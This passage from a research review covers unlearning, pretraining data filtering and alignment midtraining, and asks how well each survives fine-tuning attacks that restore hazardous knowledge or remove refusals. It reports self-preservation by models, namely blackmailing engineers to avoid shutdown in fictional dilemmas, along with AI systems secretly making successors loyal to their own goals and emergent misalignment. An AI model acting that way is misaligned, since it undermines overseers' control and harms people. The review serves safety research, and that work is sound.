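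To unlearn the French fact, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction opposite to (3, 1, 0) until the answer's strength is zero. This mostly changes the shared weight. An attacker then trains the model on Spain alone. A more selective developer would change only the weight specific to France.

| Stage | Strength for France | Strength for Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 | 4 |
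| After ordinary unlearning of France | 0 | 0.4 |
| After the attacker then trains on Spain | 3.24 | 4 |
| After selective unlearning of France | 0 | 4 |
| After the attacker then trains on Spain | 0 | 4 |

Ordinary unlearning damaged the shared weight and left the French weight mostly intact. The attacker repaired the shared weight by training on a different fact, which restored 81% of the French answer. After selective unlearning, training on the attacker's data has nothing to repair.

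Sondej and Yang found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B. In 50 unlearning runs, they noted when the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, and later attacked each model by fine-tuning. The attacks generally reversed only the unlearning done after that point. The researchers found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models, but it allows far less damage than many unlearning studies accept.

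Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, worked out how fast each direction in the activations should recover. They ranked the directions by how much the activations vary along them. In a simplified model of training, the share of the unlearning that an attacker reverses along direction k after T steps is

recoveryₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If five steps recover 99% of the change along one direction, they recover only about 5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. High-variance directions tend to be the ones that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning also changes them the most, so most of its effect lies where the attacker can undo it fastest. In Llama-3.1-8B, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these directions.

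### Removing only what is specific

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, is Sondej and Yang's attempt at the selective version. A weight matrix's update is built from the activations entering it and the gradients arriving from later layers. Before computing the update, CIR removes the parts that are common across texts:

a_specific = a − Σ (a · vᵢ) vᵢ

The v's are the average activation and the 24 directions of greatest variance. The method does the same to the gradients with 36 directions, and recalculates all of these after every pass through the data. In the example, the method would change France's activations from (3, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0).

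The relearning test checks whether traces of unlearned knowledge remain in the model. The researchers unlearned a set of hazardous facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them for 100 epochs, and tested it on the other 20%. They stopped CIR once it had raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.1%, but allowed the competing methods 3% because those achieved almost nothing within the tighter limit. CIR still reduced post-attack accuracy by 80 times as much as the best competitor in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. These ratios are so large mainly because the competitors reduced accuracy very little.

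The retest by Xiao and colleagues gives clearer results. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning on different facts. The base method pushes the outputs of the feed-forward blocks away from their original values. The last column adds their own method, which also removes the common directions from the unlearning loss.

| Facts | Original model | Base method | With CIR | With CIR and the new method |
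|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

CIR clearly helped, and it kept general exam scores within half a point of the original model's 65.1%. Some knowledge still returned, especially in cybersecurity. How well CIR works also depends on the loss it is combined with. With RMU, cybersecurity accuracy went back up to 50.5%.

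These tests measure whether a model can recover facts that the attacker doesn't supply. An attacker who has the missing facts can teach them to the model, as in the masking experiment. Sondej and Yang unlearned only a few hundred facts, and they warn that CIR may not suit tendencies such as deceptiveness. A fact depends on rare, specific representations, whereas the representations behind a tendency may appear in a large share of ordinary text. If so, CIR would treat them as irrelevant and leave them unchanged.

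### Training a fresh network on the unlearned model's outputs

Another approach is to discard the old weights and train a new network on the model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to produce the right outputs is enough to remove a capability. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since the outputs were nearly identical, the bilingual model's advantage must have come from its old weights.

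In practice, developers don't have a model to copy that entirely lacks the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues therefore applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and trained a fresh network on its outputs. They did the same with an arithmetic model, trying to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They ran each relearning attack for 500 steps at ten learning rates and kept the attacker's best result at each point. The unlearned models quickly regained the removed abilities, while the fresh networks took much longer, and some of their relearning curves came close to those of models trained on filtered data.

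The quality of the unlearned model affected the resistance of the network trained on its outputs. RMU left its arithmetic model with 62% accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on the ones it was supposed to lose, compared with 80% and 1.3% for a better method. The network trained on the RMU model's outputs was less resistant.

A fresh network needs as many training steps as the original model. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the unlearned model only partly:

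θ_start = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

N is random noise, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give a new weight of 0.212, so this setting mostly shrinks the old weights. The partly reset network then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers the wanted abilities.

The team scored resistance from 0, for unlearning alone, to 1, for filtered data:

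resistance = (P − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the unwanted skill after the attack. For example, if the attack brings the unlearned model to 80%, the filtered one to 20% and the partly reset one to 35%, the score is 0.75. Larger resets gave more resistance and cost more computing. In the language task the relationship was roughly linear, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. The strongest setting matched filtering at 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

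The results were weaker on hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed relearning in biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered general exam scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the reset model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its pretraining did. A developer that already plans to train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs could apply unlearning to the larger one first at little extra cost.

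Partly reset networks might carry an extra risk from "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs on unrelated subjects. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when both models derive from the same one, as a partly reset network and its teacher do. The effect is uneven, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found almost none in one model. The teacher might pass on something that unlearning had only hidden, but this is speculation.

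### Would an entangled good disposition last longer?

The unlearning experiments show that entanglement makes it harder for developers to remove knowledge, at least in small models. The claim that it would also make it harder for attackers to remove a good disposition is mostly an inference from those experiments. Wybitul and colleagues did not test dispositions or fine-tuning attacks.

The evidence on refusals is indirect. Arditi and colleagues removed ordinary refusals while barely reducing the models' abilities, whereas attacks on extended refusals and self-destructing defenses left the models somewhat less coherent or capable. But extended refusals also differ from ordinary ones in length and form, and SEAM, one of the self-destructing defenses, didn't stop an attacker from deleting the refusal direction.

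The two effects may not be symmetrical, because attackers can also repair collateral damage. If removing a good disposition broke representations that the model uses for everything, training on ordinary text might restore them quickly, just as the Spanish fact restored the French one. Further training failed to repair the models that SEAM had destroyed, but the damage there was close to total. An entangled disposition would probably protect a model only if repairing the damage from its removal took more resources than the attacker had.

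Researchers could use the design of the six-model experiment to test whether removing a disposition does more lasting damage to a model's general abilities when the two share representations. They would train models that differ in how much a disposition, such as honesty, shares representations with those abilities. They would then run the same attack on each model, let the attacker repair the damage with ordinary data, and compare how capable the models were once the disposition was gone.

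## Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. A developer can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in August 2025 on models with 6.9 billion weights. Other open studies of filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion.

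### A cheap filter

The pretraining data held about 410 million documents, far too many to check each one with a large model, so the researchers built a two-stage filter. For the first stage, they used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 research papers on dual-use biology, meaning work that could serve medicine or weapons. They then dropped terms that are also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, passed without further checks.

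In one test, the list flagged 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was harmless. The second stage therefore uses a small classifier to select which of the flagged documents to remove. Building the filter and running both stages took 0.83% of the computing needed to train one model.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly tested two versions of the filter. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the shorter annealing stage. The weak filter does the same in pretraining but uses the classifier during annealing, where it removed 4.96% of documents. The classifier removed any flagged document it scored as more than about 1% likely to be dangerous. With a 50% threshold, flagging followed by the classifier removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. All the models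 were trained on 550 billion tokens, and some documents were repeated for the filtered models to reach that total.

### What the filtered models knew

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity. They cover knowledge related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, so the test is only a proxy for dangerous ability.

A model can also beat random guessing on this test without seeing the questions. Random guessing gives a score of 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, and three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% from the answer options alone. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options. Random guessing gives 25% in that format too.

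| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biosecurity, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General exam (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filtered models scored near chance in the harder format. On multiple choice they scored about ten points above chance, which could come from leftover knowledge or from shortcuts that the cleanup missed. Their general ability hardly changed.

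The filtered models might also have scored badly because the filter had removed text in the exam's multiple-choice format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format probably explains little of the gap.

The models were weak for their size. The unfiltered one scored 53% on the full exam, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 72%. A stronger model might work out more of the missing material from what the filter leaves in, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

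### Attacks on the filtered models

The researchers attacked each model by fine-tuning it on the papers the keywords had come from for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Two runs changed every weight and two used LoRA. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text.

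The two defenses differed even more under benign fine-tuning. After training on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models knew no more about the removed subjects than before, whereas circuit breaking soon stopped working. This would be expected if circuit breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, because training on Wikipedia can uncover hidden knowledge but teaches the model little of what was filtered out.

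Filtering worked less well when the prompt supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions about paper abstracts, then tested the filtered models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because filtering had removed particular facts but left the ability to read a biology text and reason about it. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using the abstracts this way, and models with both defenses also resisted several other attacks better than models with only one.

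No combination of defenses withstood an attack in which the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions. The researchers point out that an attacker who can find the right passage could read it themselves, so a model that depends on the passage may add little. This is less reassuring if the passage is hard to understand.

They also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the papers in two versions, one with errors that only an expert would notice and one that was obvious nonsense full of school-level cell biology. Adding these texts to the annealing data made the models learn the real material slightly more slowly, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false texts raised the models' scores more often than they lowered them. The researchers suspect that the texts gave the models a general familiarity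 with biology that helped them guess, and that thousands of unrelated errors don't form a coherent false belief.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter misses dangerous passages in otherwise harmless documents, and a model can still learn from those passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English documents but learned some French from phrases quoted in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered pretraining data token by token. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. A small classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, the model still reads the medical tokens but gets no training signal for predicting them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the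 model never sees it.

In models with 521 million weights, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, with less damage to biology. The researchers then trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights and expressed the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = (computing used for the filtered model) / (computing with which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss)

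For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. These ratios are so large partly because loss falls slowly as computing grows. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used, a slowdown of 30 means a loss 19% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a slowdown of 7,000 means one 56% higher. The ratio also doesn't measure the resources an attack requires, since an attacker doesn't repeat the pretraining.

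Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Introducing random errors into even a small share of the labels made the filter much less effective, though a developer can compensate by removing more text and training a larger model on what remains.

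### How fast filtered models relearn

Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers from PubMed, a public database, until the models predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the one treated with the unlearning method RMU, and the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over treating a finished model was therefore much smaller here than in the biosecurity experiment, where it was a factor of ten or more.

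*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to document filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, it takes one step that raises the loss on some of the removed medical documents. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered model.

| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.10 |
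| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 2.09 |

Suppression made relearning take 20 times as long in the larger model, with almost no change in the loss on general text, though it raised the loss on biology questions somewhat more than filtering alone did. Adding false documents in the earlier study also went beyond filtering, but it failed. Perhaps suppression worked better because it only makes the true text less likely, without training the model to predict anything in its place. Glarou and Jaggi found that simple suppression also beat six alternatives, several of which trained the model to predict something specific instead. But they trained each model only once, and 2.09 million tokens is just 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining data.

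100,000 tokens is far less than the 305 million in the biosecurity attack, but the two figures measure different things. The first is how much training a filtered model needs to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model that has had no extra training on such papers. The second is the length of an attack after which models still did poorly on factual questions. Some of the early improvement in predicting medical papers may come from learning how they are written, which would count as recovery even if the model had learned no medicine. The masking experiments by Shilov and colleagues weakly support this explanation. They tested on the same kind of text as the pretraining data, so there was no new style to learn, and their filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up.

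Results from protein models are less favorable to filtering. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. As in language models, filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, while performance on other proteins stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one data-center GPU and cost $47 to $79.

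In this study, larger models needed more data to recover the filtered knowledge, even as a share of the pretraining data. Rathi and Radford had found that this share fell with model size. The results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, which lowers the share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

### A challenge to the original result

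When the biosecurity study came out, Stephen Casper, one of its lead authors, said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts" (University of Oxford, 2025). The paper was more cautious and warned that other attacks would probably do better.

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reported such an attack on the original models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that a model that lacks information won't necessarily learn it slowly. Two sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training, and an attacker can easily switch from one set to the other before fine-tuning.

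The researchers trained the models for 293 steps on most of the biosecurity exam and kept 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, weights changed first | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The change closed the gap on the training questions and closed more than half of it on the other questions. Changing the unfiltered model's weights in the opposite way made it learn even more slowly than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for such changes.

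Their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. They used the full exam, including the questions that models can guess. An accuracy of 54% is within the range other models reached without reading the questions, so the filtered model may have learned to take the exam without learning any biology. Questions about some facts also can't teach a model unrelated facts it has never seen. They didn't repeat the original attack of 10,000 steps on scientific papers, and they used a simple form of gradient descent at one learning rate.

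The theoretical point is sound, though. The original study compared filtered and unfiltered models as their developers left them, but an attacker could change the weights first. Someone should repeat the long attack on models with changed weights, using the cleaned-up exam, before anyone relies on the figure of 10,000 steps.

### Data as the attacker's obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50, and think it would be enough to undo the effect of filtering if the attacker already had suitable data.

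The case for filtering therefore depends heavily on how hard it is for an attacker to obtain the missing knowledge. Almost anyone could write the ten examples that remove a model's refusals, but restoring missing knowledge requires finding good texts that contain it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and infer that a good attack collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Truly dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble than the proxy material they used. They chose not to publish the documents their filter removed.

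The $200,000 figure is a loose guide because it includes writing exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and covers subjects other than biology. The biology collection consists of published papers. The researchers also say that nobody yet understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to the success of the attack.

The data requirement probably gives more protection in some subjects than in others. It gives little for the protein models, because the missing sequences are available in large public databases. It should give more where the important knowledge is scattered, secret or hard to distinguish from false information.

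### What developers say about their own filtering

By the time of the biosecurity study, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these filters resemble the ones in the published experiments.

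Developers left certain viral data out of the pretraining sets for two biological models, Evo 2 for genomes and ESM3-open for proteins. ESM3-open's developers showed that this made the model worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues ran their study because, they say, nobody had properly measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo such a filter in a biological model.

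### Knowledge and propensities

Earlier work suggested that leaving toxic and harmful text out of pretraining does not produce lasting good behavior, even if leaving out dangerous biology produces lasting ignorance. Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues, filtered out toxic and harmful text and then gave the models ordinary safety training. Some of the filtered models were more vulnerable to hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. Both groups suspected that a model has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it.

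O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. The fine-tuning attack used 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers and ran for 1,218 steps. The researchers then gave the models 250 new requests, and GPT-4o judged whether the models complied and how useful their answers were.

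The filtered model and its variants were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and not in every comparison. They were much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. Circuit breaking worked well on these models, but benign training quickly undid it when it was used on knowledge. Training the models to give plausible but useless answers to harmful requests mostly failed.

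These results fit the researchers' hypothesis that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity, willingness to comply or commitment to certain principles. If the hypothesis is right, the idea that bad data can make a model safer would apply only to propensities.

Ordinary text is full of questions followed by helpful answers, and toxicity filters don't remove them. A model that has learned to answer questions needs no toxic examples to answer a harmful one. But it could not learn the result of an experiment from any amount of general text that never describes the experiment.

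But the evidence comes from comparing two experiments that used different filters, attacks and measures. The models had 1.7 billion weights in one experiment and 6.9 billion in the other, and only one set had been through instruction training. The strong filter also removed more than 8% of the documents, so the experiment doesn't directly show that dangerous knowledge sits in a very small share of them.

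The same results could also arise because a few examples of compliance teach a model to comply with requests of every kind, whereas a few facts teach it only those facts. If so, removing a propensity from the pretraining data would give little protection, however rare the propensity had been, because an attacker could restore it with a few examples.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding made-up facts and habits to a pretraining corpus and varying how many documents contain each. They would then filter out the same number of documents for a fact and for a habit, and count the fine-tuning steps needed to bring each one back. If the difference comes from the number of documents, a rare habit should be about as slow to return as a rare fact, and widely mentioned facts should be hard to filter out. If it comes mainly from how widely models generalize from a few examples,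 even the rarest habit should return quickly. The models would need to be the same size and go through the same later training.

Rathi and Radford also tested how easily a filtered model learns to refuse, by training their largest models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

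The researchers suggest that the token-filtered model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model that has seen little toxic text may not recognize it. The filtered models' performance on medical text fits this explanation: they could distinguish medicine from other subjects but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The experiment didn't test whether the new refusals would survive further training.

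Rathi and Radford think their results probably extend to filtering out text that might encourage misaligned behavior, such as stories about AI systems that turn against people. But the hypothesis of O'Brien and colleagues implies that this would give little lasting protection, because a tendency to misbehave doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Neither group tested such a filter.

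## Placing values in pretraining and midtraining

Most developers teach a model its values last, in post-training, and a little further training can undo them. Work on elasticity, a model's tendency to drift back toward its pretraining behavior, suggests that values taught earlier might last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (January 2026) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tried both removing text about AI systems from the training data and adding text in which AI systems behave well.

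### Adding examples of good conduct

Each of the four models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model used the ordinary data. The second used the same data after a keyword filter removed documents that mention AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining text. The third and fourth used the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in the third model's synthetic documents and badly in the fourth's.

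Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models had written synthetic documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 per question for each kind of conduct. The documents included articles, lectures and stories, and explained why the AI system rejected the alternative. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

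The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The last column gives the rate on the first set of questions after identical post-training, with a prompt telling the model that it is helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
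| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The improvement on questions without matching documents suggests that the model learned more than a list of answers, although those questions had the same format and covered similar risks. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, but it lowered average accuracy on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%.

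Post-training used more than two million example conversations, followed by training on preferences between answers. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, whereas the synthetic documents concerned deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The difference between 9% and 34% (13% and 35% without the prompt) survived a lot of later training, but little of that training dealt with deception or power-seeking.

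The effects of early training may not always last. The model trained on text about bad conduct began as the worst of the four, but after post-training it was better than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They also found that post-training removed most of the differences between the models on questions about narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy.

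The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an ordinary model trained without the added documents, had a similarly low rate, choosing the bad action 8% of the time with the same prompt. It differs from the experimental models in too many ways for a direct comparison, but its result suggests that good post-training might have closed much of the gap.

### Further training on harmless and harmful data

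Tice and colleagues next trained the finished models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates of bad choices stayed near their post-training levels, and the researchers saw no sign of the drift back toward earlier levels that elasticity would predict.

This result is encouraging about benign fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about the value of teaching early. The model trained on ordinary data had improved during post-training, and it also kept its improvement through benign fine-tuning. Conduct learned late therefore seems to have survived this fine-tuning about as well as conduct learned early.

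When the researchers fine-tuned the four models on harmful data, by contrast, all four developed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The data consisted of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports, and none of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection. After training on the financial advice, the model pretrained with added synthetic documents about good conduct recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The misalignment appeared even though the fine-tuning data contained no stories about AI systems seizing power and so did not directly contradict the synthetic documents.

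### Does earlier work better?

The same study varied when the documents about good conduct entered training. The table gives the rates of bad choices on the first set of questions.

| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Before post-training | After, no prompt | After, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 14% |
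| In a short stage after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The short final stage worked almost as well as adding documents throughout, and used about a tenth as many documents. A developer could therefore add such a stage to an existing base model, which costs far less than repeating pretraining.

There is weak evidence that early teaching is more stable. Without the prompt, the rate rose by only 4 points during post-training for the model that saw the documents throughout, compared with 18 points for the model that saw them only in midtraining and 14 for the one that saw them in the final stage. But the last two models started lower and had more room to rise. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

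The documents about bad conduct showed nearly the opposite pattern, and their effect lasted better when they appeared later in training. When they appeared throughout, the model made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model did. After post-training and without the prompt, the model made bad choices 45% of the time when the documents appeared only in midtraining and 46% when they appeared only in the final stage, compared with 35% for the ordinary model.

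Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing with a different method. Safety pretraining, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes harmful documents instead of simply deleting them:

- A language model rewrites harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the dangers.
- The most harmful passages become conversations in which someone makes a request and an assistant declines it.
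- In one version, a warning tag also appears at random places in harmful documents, so that the model learns to predict the tag when text becomes harmful.

SafeBeam uses the tag in decoding, the procedure that chooses each next token from the model's probabilities. Ordinary decoding here picked at random from the ten most likely tokens. SafeBeam instead keeps ten candidate answers as it writes and discards the half in which the warning tag has the highest probability of coming next.

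Sam and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the changes at the start, after 20% of training, or after 60%, using only safe text until then. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout. They tested each model before and after instruction training, and again after one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics problems.

With SafeBeam, the earliest start was best at all three stages, including after the mathematics training. With ordinary decoding, the safest base and instruction-tuned models began the changes after 20% or 60% of pretraining. The paper gives three different answers for the best start after mathematics training with ordinary decoding: 20–60% in the abstract, about 20% in the text, and either 0% or 20% in a caption. The experiment probably shows only that starting within the first fifth of pretraining worked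 well, without identifying the best point more precisely.

With ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. This fits the earlier suspicion that a model needs some knowledge of harmful behavior to avoid it.

Starting early made safe and harmful text easier to tell apart in the model's activations, especially with the tags, and SafeBeam uses that distinction to choose an answer. But someone who downloads the weights can use ordinary decoding instead, and the model may then still produce harmful text despite being able to recognize it.

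The comparison also doesn't fully isolate timing, because models that started earlier saw more rewritten text and more refusals. Sam and colleagues point out that models with more of this data weren't consistently safer, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results. They didn't fine-tune the models on harmful examples.

### Documents that explain a model's values

Developers can also use midtraining documents to describe the values they intend a model to have. They hope that fine-tuning on examples of some of these values will then lead the model to adopt the others.

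Chloe Li and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. In one experiment, documents explained a preference for cream cheese by either its affordability or its connection with America. The fine-tuning examples then showed only the preference. A model that had absorbed the first explanation should come to favor affordable things in general, and one that had absorbed the second should come to favor American things.

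Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether the midtraining changed what the model learned from fine-tuning, or whether each stage simply had its own effect. For a trait T, they calculated

interaction = T(both stages) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(midtraining only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model favors American things 10% of the time with neither stage, 30% with midtraining alone, 20% with fine-tuning alone and 60% with both. Adding the separate effects of 20 and 10 points to the 10% baseline gives 40%, and the interaction is the remaining 20 points. Of the twelve interactions Baines and colleagues measured, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been due to chance. Midtraining can therefore shape what a model learns from fine-tuning, but the effect was small and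 inconsistent at this scale.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a similar approach at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. An earlier Anthropic case study had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about an AI that behaves well. This training reduced the bad behavior by more than a factor of three.

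Kutasov and colleagues expected the documents to work partly because, once a model has a detailed picture of a character, fine-tuning on a few of the character's traits should bring out the rest. They also expected the documents to change what the model assumes about AI characters in general. Tice's group had found fiction much less effective than article-like documents, perhaps because many of a story's tokens go to plot and scenery, or because the group's models were too small to apply the stories' lessons to more serious situations.

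Anthropic's researchers also tested whether the benefit survived reinforcement learning. They took versions of a small Claude model trained on different data and rewarded each for harmless behavior. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout training. But the reward favored the same kind of behavior as the documents, so this was a milder test than neutral or opposing training would have been.

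OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported less encouraging results. The benefits mostly faded during later reasoning training, and the more realistic tests showed no clear improvement. In most settings, documents about badly behaved AI helped about as much as documents about well-behaved AI. This and the similar result from Tice's group suggest that some of the benefit may come from making the model familiar with the relevant concepts rather than from teaching it to imitate good examples.

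### A stress test

Most of these studies asked whether early lessons survive ordinary later training. Baines and colleagues published a harsher test in September 2026, using an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk could follow either of two rules:

- Under the Charter, a crew must have the necessary skills and must not have sailed too often that week. Voyages then go to qualified crews in an order based mainly on how much work they have had. Price plays no part.
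- Under the Coin rule, the voyage goes to the crew that costs least.

The researchers midtrained models on documents describing clerks who follow one of the two rules, mixed with an equal amount of general text. Control models saw only general text. After some instruction training, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which both rules gave the same answer, then tested it on assignments where the rules disagreed.

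In 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) in a second version, the rules conflicted and the clerk chose the cheapest crew. The table shows how often each model followed the Charter in the test. GLM-4.5-Air is an open model with 110 billion weights.

| Model and midtraining | Both rules always agree | With 164 Coin examples |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, general text only | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million Charter tokens | 90% | 13% |
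| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion Charter tokens | 89% | 17% |
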